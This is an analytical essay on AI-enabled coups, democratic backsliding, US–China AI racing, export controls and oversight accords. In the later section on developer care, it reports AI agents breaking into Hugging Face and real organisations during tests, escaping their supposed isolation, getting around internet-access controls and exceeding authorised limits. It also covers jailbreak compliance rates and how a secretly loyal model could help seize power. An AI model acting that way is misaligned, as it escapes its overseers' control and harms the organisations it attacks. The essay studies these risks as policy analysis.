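Exclusive access to the most capable AI would give a few people millions of AI strategists, hackers and weapons designers. They could take over the army's robots or build their own. They might not need many, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. The proposed remedy is to share the most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, and to tell outsiders what the models can do and how the company that built them is using its computing power. Sharing access conflicts with the need to protect the public from misuse, which led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview. A sensible compromise would be to keep such a model from the public but give it to institutions that have reason to distrust one another, such as Congress and the president's agencies.

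Nobody has yet staged a coup using AI in place of human helpers, and rich democracies have been very stable. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had fallen between 1950 and 1990 in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But that stability probably depended partly on plotters needing many people's help, so we can't rely on it if AI provides that help instead.

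### Losing leverage without a coup

An elected leader can also become an autocrat through a series of steps that each look legal. Backsliding, the gradual weakening of a democracy's elections, courts and press by those in office, usually takes many staff. Lawyers draft the decrees, tax inspectors harass the owner of a newspaper that criticizes the government, and new recruits replace officials who resign. Some of these people refuse, leak documents or work slowly. AI could do their jobs without objecting, and could also search old laws for forgotten powers.

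Citizens would lose bargaining power even if no leader tried to take it from them. Income and payroll taxes on individuals provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If AI did most of the paid work, the money would have to come from a few companies instead, and a president would have more reason to please their owners than to please a hundred million former workers. Governments that live on oil revenue are in a similar position, and many of them are autocracies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of income. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians as soldiers, teachers and engineers, so its experience is only partly reassuring.

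People could still vote, but a losing president who no longer needed officials and soldiers could ignore the result. Backsliding at least gives voters more time than a coup to notice and react.

### Who decides what American AI may do

A dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best evidence so far of who would control powerful AI in the United States. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published in February 2026, Amodei (2026) refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He thought such weapons might one day be vital for defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them. The department insisted on "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened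 to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. He pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused, and the department formally applied the label in early March. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that defence contractors must now certify that they don't use Anthropic's models in military work.

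The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative site PJ Media, explains that the law in the California case is mainly about adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who could disrupt it.

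ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Gregory Katsas's majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought only its actions mattered. Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

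The ruling weakens one of the safeguards against coups. Davidson and his co-authors want companies to write limits into their government contracts and train their models to follow them, but the department can now exclude a company partly for doing so. Under this ruling, the department can't force Anthropic to build what it wants, but it can buy from a less scrupulous rival.

The department also has a reasonable democratic argument. American voters elected the president but not Amodei, who himself accepts that the government, not a company, makes military decisions. A company's power to stop a model from doing things the company dislikes can protect the public from a bad president, but a bad chief executive could use the same power to train the model to serve the company. The department's fear that a supplier might tamper with a model's design resembles the fear of secret loyalties.

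Congress could settle the matter by deciding which uses are lawful. It had not done so for either of the disputed uses, so the judges debated supply chains instead. Without such a law, "any lawful use" means in practice whatever the government's lawyers will approve, at least until a court reviews it. In 2002, for example, Justice Department lawyers told the CIA that it could legally waterboard prisoners.

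No single institution controls American AI today. The president and his defence secretary choose which models the armed forces use, companies choose how to train them, and courts settle some of the disputes months later.

### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and the heads or founders of six companies, including Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists four layers of control that each company promises to set up:

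1. Monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and that there is no common government-appointed auditor or agreed method of testing. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law later may make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

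The accord helps guard against loss of control, but does much less to prevent someone from using obedient AI to take power. It aims for technology to behave "as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A model that is secretly loyal to a chief executive behaves exactly as he intended. An outside auditor might discover the loyalty, but would report it to a committee of the company's board, which the chief executive may have chosen. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, can choose Meta's board because he controls a majority of the shareholders' votes. The accord's four layers also apply only to companies, so they don't limit what a president may do with a model that passes every test.

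### A rule for democracies and its enforcement

Amodei has proposed a limit of that kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes his rule that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would completely ban governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people. He is more willing to accept autonomous weapons and AI that advises on strategy, because a democracy may need them to defend itself. His main fear about the weapons is too few "fingers on the button", which is the danger in the arithmetic about plots.

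The two prohibitions apply only at home. Amodei thinks democracies may use the same tools against autocracies, and wants their intelligence services to weaken those governments from within. This leaves foreigners with much less protection and also endangers citizens, because a tool built for use abroad is easy to use at home. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency, whose main job is foreign intelligence, secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. It stopped in 2015, after Edward Snowden, an employee of one of its contractors, had told journalists about the programme. If AI systems had run it, there might have been no employee to expose it.

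A writer in Current Affairs objects that Amodei explains how much power these systems give their owners and then supplies the systems to the US military under its present leadership. Amodei would presumably answer that he kept his two limits when the department demanded that he drop them. He did, and Anthropic lost a large customer as a result. But his refusal doesn't protect anyone if the government uses another company's model or a future head of Anthropic gives in.

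In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggested laws that would be harder to evade:

- Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and judges or a legal panel might control an "off switch".
- Neither the armed forces nor the police could use fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.
- The government could no longer buy Americans' personal data in bulk from companies and analyse it, which it can now do without a warrant.
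- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI as capable as the government's own.

The off switch is the most important of these, because it replaces the soldier who refuses an order. But the executive branch would buy the weapons, specify how the switch worked and guard the computers that ran it. A judge could not be sure the switch worked unless her own experts could test it. The ban on buying data would be simpler to write, but even that has proved difficult to pass. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the government from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

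Amodei has also suggested a constitutional amendment. It would bind later presidents and Congresses more firmly than a statute, but 38 states would have to ratify it. The last amendment ratified within ten years of being proposed was the one that lowered the voting age to 18, in 1971.

### How democratic the United States is now

The argument for an American lead usually assumes that the United States is a liberal democracy. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates nearly every country, says in its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) that the United States lost that status in 2025 for the first time in over fifty years. V-Dem now places it one category lower, among the electoral democracies, which hold real elections but have weaker courts, legislatures or civil liberties. It classes China as a closed autocracy, the lowest of its four categories.

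V-Dem also gives each country a score between 0 and 1. *American Democracy Reaches 50-Year Low* (2026) reports that the United States' score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, ranking it 51st of 179 countries. China's score has been around 0.04 in recent years.

To produce the scores, V-Dem sends detailed questions to thousands of experts, most of them academics, and usually has about five answer each question about a country. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who are consistently harsher or more lenient than others. Let *E* be the score for elections and the freedoms they depend on, adjusted so that middling values count for less, and let *L* be the score for courts, legislative oversight and individual liberties. The overall score is

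(*E* + *L* + 2*EL*) ÷ 4.

If *E* stays at 0.70 while *L* falls from 0.95 to 0.65, the overall score falls from about 0.75 to about 0.57, even though elections are as good as before. These component values are invented, but the real decline seems to have mainly followed this pattern. Particle News' *V-Dem 2025 Report Says U.S. Is No Longer a Liberal Democracy* says that V-Dem blames power concentrated in the executive, government by decree and the evasion of court rulings, and still rates the mechanics of American elections as intact.

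Critics doubt that expert opinion is a reliable measure of democracy. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Researchers at V-Dem replied that today's leaders often weaken democracy while continuing to hold elections, which such measures would miss. Academics may also score the United States more harshly because the Trump administration has cut the funding of many universities. V-Dem's model can correct for one unusually harsh expert but not for a bias that all the experts share.

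The size of the American decline is therefore uncertain, but no plausible bias could explain the gap of more than half the scale between the United States and China. V-Dem's ratings support the claim that the United States is a much weaker democracy than it was, but not the claim that the two countries no longer differ much.

### What the remaining checks are worth

A weakened democracy still has courts, elections, state governments and rival companies. Anthropic defied the defence department, sued it, won one of its two cases and kept selling its models to other federal agencies. Z.ai would be very unlikely to do the same to the People's Liberation Army. State governments run American elections, so a president can't simply cancel them, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI transparency without waiting for Congress. Rival companies could examine one another's models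 for secret loyalties and would have a commercial reason to publish what they found.

However, these checks are slow. Nearly seven months passed between the department's label and the appeals court's ruling, while a government can start using a new AI capability within weeks. The checks could also all fail for the same reason. If four checks each have a 30% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance of all four failing is less than 1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that someone gets exclusive access to AI that can defeat all four, the chance of all four failing rises to about 11%. Adding a fifth check would barely reduce that risk, but preventing exclusive access would remove nearly all of it.

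An 11% risk of permanent autocracy would be terrible, but it should be compared with the risk under a Chinese lead. China is already an autocracy, so the risk there is that it remains one permanently. If that risk were 70%, which is also an invented figure, an American lead would be safer by 59 percentage points. Someone who thinks American institutions are weak enough to put the American risk at 50% would still prefer an American lead, but by only 20 points. A race could remove much of that advantage if it led the armed forces to adopt AI before anyone had secured it against a coup.

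The United States may be in more danger than China of a company building a private army of AI systems. American chief executives have more freedom to train their models as they like, whereas the CCP probably watches its companies too closely to let this happen. But the party supervises them to protect its own leaders' power, so the same supervision makes it easier for Xi to obtain AI loyal to him.

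In the United States, much depends on when Congress acts. It could require a court-controlled off switch now, while a president would still need soldiers and officials to help him ignore the law. Once he no longer needed them, he could ignore it on his own.

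## What this implies for racing, slowing down or sharing control

Congress would have less time to pass such a law if the United States were racing China to build more powerful AI. Preferring an American lead doesn't by itself justify racing, because racing has downsides and may do little to change who leads. Many people with that preference still conclude that the country should race.

Officials decide whether to approve a shipment of chips, require a safety test or ask companies to pause, and each decision changes the American lead by weeks or months. Suppose the best guess is that the United States will finish six months ahead, give or take six months (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six). Its chance of finishing first is then 84%. A crash programme that added three months to the expected lead would raise that chance to 93%, and no programme, however reckless, could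 raise it by more than 16 percentage points.

### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasts two ways of thinking about transformative AI in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, published on Cold Takes. The "competition" frame focuses on which governments and companies get it first. People who think this way tend to favour faster development in countries they trust and a tougher foreign policy towards the others. In the "caution" frame, the main concern is that nobody builds it in a hurry, so people want more trust between the great powers and less investment in AI.

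In Karnofsky's ranking of how the transition could go, the worst outcome is AI systems pursuing their own goals. The second worst is a scramble in which powers with advanced technology try to outgrow or attack one another. A negotiated settlement would be better, and a long reflection better still. Either country could bring about the two worst outcomes.

Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but fears that people will overrate competition. He argues that helping the good guys win is more exciting than preventing an accident, that people are too confident about who the good guys are, and that speeding up a favoured company can be very profitable. These are reasons to distrust enthusiasm for racing, but they don't show that racing is wrong. He also points out that a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it gains a large enough lead to slow down later.

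Whether racing makes sense depends a lot on how hard alignment is. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. Two people at those extremes would disagree about racing even if they agreed about the Chinese government's record.

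### When a preference becomes a reason to race

A rough test combines the two frames. Racing pays if

*p* × *k* × *s* × *d* > *c* × *V*.

The letters *p* and *c* have new meanings here:

- *p* is the chance that humans keep control of AI if the country races.
- *k* is the chance that a lead becomes lasting control.
- *s* is how much racing raises the chance that the preferred side leads.
- *d* is the gap in value between the two sides' futures, where 1 is the best possible future and 0 is a future in which humans have lost control.
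- *c* is how much racing adds to the chance of losing control.
- *V* is the average value of a future that humans control, if nobody races.

Suppose *p* = 0.8, *k* = 0.3, *s* = 0.15, *c* = 0.02 and *V* = 0.5, which are all illustrative values. The loss from racing is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010. If *d* is 0.2, the gain is 0.0072, so the country shouldn't race. If *d* is 0.5, the gain is 0.018, so it should. The gain equals the loss when *d* is about 0.28.

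So someone can be sure that an American future would be better and still oppose racing. Someone who expects all futures to be poor can support racing even if she thinks the gap is small. With these figures, racing is worthwhile whenever *d* is more than about 56% of *V*. In the earlier example about longtermists, *d* was only 0.076, but the American-led future was worth only 0.145, so *d* was about 52% of *V*, just below the threshold.

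Whether racing is worthwhile is very sensitive to *c*, the amount it adds to the risk of losing control. At *d* = 0.2, racing is no longer worthwhile if *c* is more than 1.4 percentage points, and at *d* = 0.5 the limit is 3.6 points. Experts' estimates of the danger range from 5% to 95%, so they can't estimate *c* that precisely. Anyone who is confident that racing is right must therefore believe either that *d* is very large or that racing adds almost no risk.

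The test also leaves out the risk of war and the risk that a hurried American programme would help someone seize power at home, which would make the American future worse and shrink *d*. It also omits possible benefits of a longer lead, which might make the leader more likely to keep control of the future or give its developers time for safety work. If a policy lengthened the lead and also reduced the danger, *c* would be negative and the policy would be worthwhile whatever anyone thought of Chinese values.

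### If both countries race

A Chinese official can apply the same test with his own preferences. If both countries race equally hard, neither gains on the other, so *s* is zero, but both have added to the danger. The table shows the results for the United States with the same illustrative numbers, assuming the Chinese effort would be as effective and as risky as the American one.

| | If *d* = 0.2 | If *d* = 0.5 |
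|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 0 | 0 |
| Only the United States races | −0.003 | +0.008 |
| Only China races | −0.017 | −0.028 |
| Both race | −0.020 | −0.020 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by holding back under the smaller gap and by racing under the larger one. If China's leaders feel the same way about an American victory, both countries race and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here only because each country thinks so badly of a future led by the other.

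Forethought is more hopeful, because the countries would face this choice repeatedly and could hardly hide a sudden acceleration from each other's spies. It adds that both countries' leaders would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since people at the top have the most to lose from upheaval. One country could start by pledging to limit how much new power generation it builds each year, and the other could follow.

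How well this works depends on how soon countries detect cheating. Suppose *d* is 0.5, each generation of models is one round, and there is a 60% chance after each round that another follows. A country that catches its rival cheating races from then on. A cheating country loses 0.022 overall if its rival notices after one round and 0.005 if it notices after two, but gains 0.005 if the rival takes three. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of AI companies, which use their best systems internally before releasing them. A longer delay before release lets a cheating company build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Forethought similarly worries that during an intelligence explosion, a country might overtake its rival before the rival found out.

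Fear of disaster can also make self-interested countries stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or accept a moratorium, and sets the safety level of a racing country at 85%. In a simplified version, suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − *W* and disaster is worth 0. If both countries pause, each has an even chance of winning, so pausing has an expected value of 1 − *W*/2. A country that races alone is certain to win unless there is a disaster, so racing has an expected value of 0.85. Racing is therefore better only if losing is more than 30% worse than winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms race for ever if the risk is low but don't race if it is high. The most dangerous case may be one where the risk is serious but neither government believes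 it is.

### Why a larger lead can mean more care

Anthropic says a close race tempts developers to skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

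Teams also feel some enmity, *e*, towards each other. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by *L* and chooses safety *x*. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *x* − *L*, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*x*. It therefore holds back as long as

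(1 − *e*)*x* ≥ *x* − *L*, which means *x* ≤ *L* ÷ *e*.

The leader can afford that much safety and no more. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

This supports Anthropic's position up to a point, since a larger lead makes the leader more careful. But halving the enmity between rivals improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and a policy that lengthens the lead while increasing enmity may not improve safety at all. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 40%.

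Enmity here is close to what *d* measures in the racing test, namely how bad a team thinks the other side's victory would be. Persuading Washington that a Chinese victory would be terrible, and Beijing that an American one would be, therefore strengthens the case for racing and also makes the race more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed worse.

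In the Armstrong model, a team too far behind gives up, which is a weakness of the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were drawn to unsafe choices when they were behind and had a chance to recover, even if they weren't especially fond of risk. A long American lead might make American developers more careful and Chinese ones less so, though governments aren't experimental subjects. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a reckless developer in second place could cause one too.

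In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding cites against Anthropic a finding that extra competitors can reduce the danger. This finding supports him only weakly, because it is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and it holds only if teams know their own capability but not their rivals'. Even then, with enmity at one half, five teams become safer than two only once the risk has fallen to about 5%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity set to 1 and capabilities that can differ by up to 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows how capable anyone is, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is closely matched with a rival has more reason to cut corners. Openness may still be essential to ending a race, because countries that want to agree on a slower pace need to know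 what their rivals are doing.

### Whose developers are more careful

Some people prefer an American lead because they expect American developers to be more careful, and Anthropic cites two findings that support this expectation. CAISI tested models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's usual refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

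The 94% figure is striking, but R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and the test measures how easily a criminal can misuse a model. A model that refuses every criminal might still escape its developer's control. The publication figure reflects how open companies are, and a company could test carefully without publishing the results. Together, the two figures suggest that American companies put more effort into safety, but they don't show that those companies could control a much more capable system.

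Events in 2026 give reason to doubt that they could. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

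Both companies then slowed down. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped much more of its work on its most capable models after an agent got around controls on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

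We can't compare this record with China's, because American companies run more capable agents, which gives them more opportunities for such accidents, and because they disclosed theirs, whereas a Chinese company might not. The pauses show that American companies will sometimes stop, which fits the idea that a lead leaves room for caution. But OpenAI's two-week pause in August used up only about a twelfth of a six-month lead, so we can't tell whether the company would stop if that meant falling behind.

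Even a modest difference in how careful developers are could change the result of the racing test. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of losing control would be five percentage points higher under a Chinese lead than under an American one. Making an American lead 15 points more likely would then add 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00375 to the gain from racing. With *d* = 0.2, the total gain rises from 0.0072 to about 0.011, just above the expected loss from racing. The comparison between developers therefore needs much better evidence than two statistics from 2025.

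### Slowing the rival instead

A country can lengthen its lead by slowing its rival down instead of hurrying. American export controls on AI chips are meant to do this. In the test's terms, the controls raise *s* without directly raising *c*, so people who fear a reckless race can support them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round of demands perhaps another 1%. Together they would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, as the essay estimates, the safety rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

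Chip policy has far larger effects. The essay cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 with no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips. Someone who opposes safety tests for fear of China therefore has a stronger reason to oppose selling it those chips. The argument doesn't extend to Amodei's proposed slowdown, though, because a year's delay would set the United States back far more than six days would.

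The US rule of 19 November, which the Commerce Department announced on 16 November, is meant to close a gap in the older controls, which covered selling chips but not renting them. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that Chinese companies could get a quarter of their computing power by remote access by the end of 2026, and a third a year later. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that will give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of 2024 on roughly 2,000 chips of a similar generation, so the limit is low enough to affect training on that scale.

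The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But the policy may not last. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested that week that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

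Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so Ding's worry about a Chinese chip industry looks distant. His point about cooperation is stronger. Any treaty to slow AI down would need a way to count and monitor chips, perhaps through devices built into them. Inspectors could use such devices if China's AI ran on American chips, but not if it ran on chips that China had designed to be free of American influence. Export controls also increase enmity, which in the Armstrong model can cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

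Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits that inspectors can verify. Anthropic expects talks to go best when the American advantage is large. A large advantage gives China something to ask for, but China has no reason to bargain if it thinks the United States will never give up that advantage.

### What the four positions recommend

People within each position disagree with one another, so the table gives only the general tendency.

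| Position | Export controls | Pace | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies should lead | Tighten them and close loopholes | Slow down as far as the lead allows | Negotiate with China from strength |
| The leading country matters less | Doubtful, because they speed up China's own chip industry and sour relations | Don't use China as an excuse to avoid precautions | Begin now, without waiting for a larger lead |
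| Central direction or Chinese traditions have merits | End them, as Beijing demands | Keep AI under human control, with a state strong enough to stop it | Use the United Nations and WAICO |
| No single state's values should decide | Possibly use targeted ones to keep an autocracy from dominating | Slow the fastest phase and postpone irreversible steps | Agree in advance to share power and benefits |

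The sharpest disagreement is over what a lead should be used for. Amodei wants democracies to have one partly so that they can slow down. Forethought describes how a leading country might do this. Its government could choose not to pool different companies' chips, even though pooling them would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. It could also require people to stay involved in AI research even after AI could do the work faster. Forethought would still prefer a coalition to hold the lead, or at least a country where several companies share it.

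A lead is much less valuable to an outsider if nobody plans to use it to make AI safer. If American officials can't say how long a lead would be enough, as Qian found in Washington, neither Beijing nor the woman in Lagos can count on the promised slowdown. A government could make that promise more believable by stating in advance what length of lead, or what warning sign in a model's behaviour, would cause it to require companies to pause.

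Some measures make sense in every row. Cold Takes lists alignment research among the actions that help whichever frame is right, and sharing methods for testing dangerous models also helps in every case. If both countries get better at detecting an AI that deceives its developers, the risk of losing control falls and neither gains on the other. The exception is a method that also makes models more capable, because each government would want to keep it to itself.

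### Where the talks stand

In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls them an AI dialogue.

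The channel could be useful in an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank by accident, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them.

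US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi was narrower and covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

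The new understanding is broader but vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it appears in no written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. These details matter because a general who approves a list of a thousand targets in ten seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

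Relations between the US and Chinese armed forces have improved a little. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes two rounds of military talks in November on avoiding accidents and managing crises. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not seeking to change China's regime. This assurance matters for the race because a government that fears for its survival has the most reason to gamble on AI. But Chinese leaders may give more weight to the chip rule, which came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

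None of these talks covers how fast either country develops AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Xi wants China to catch up. If Victor Shih is right that party leaders fear losing control of AI, they have a selfish reason to discuss limits, but they would want the stronger side to accept limits too. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
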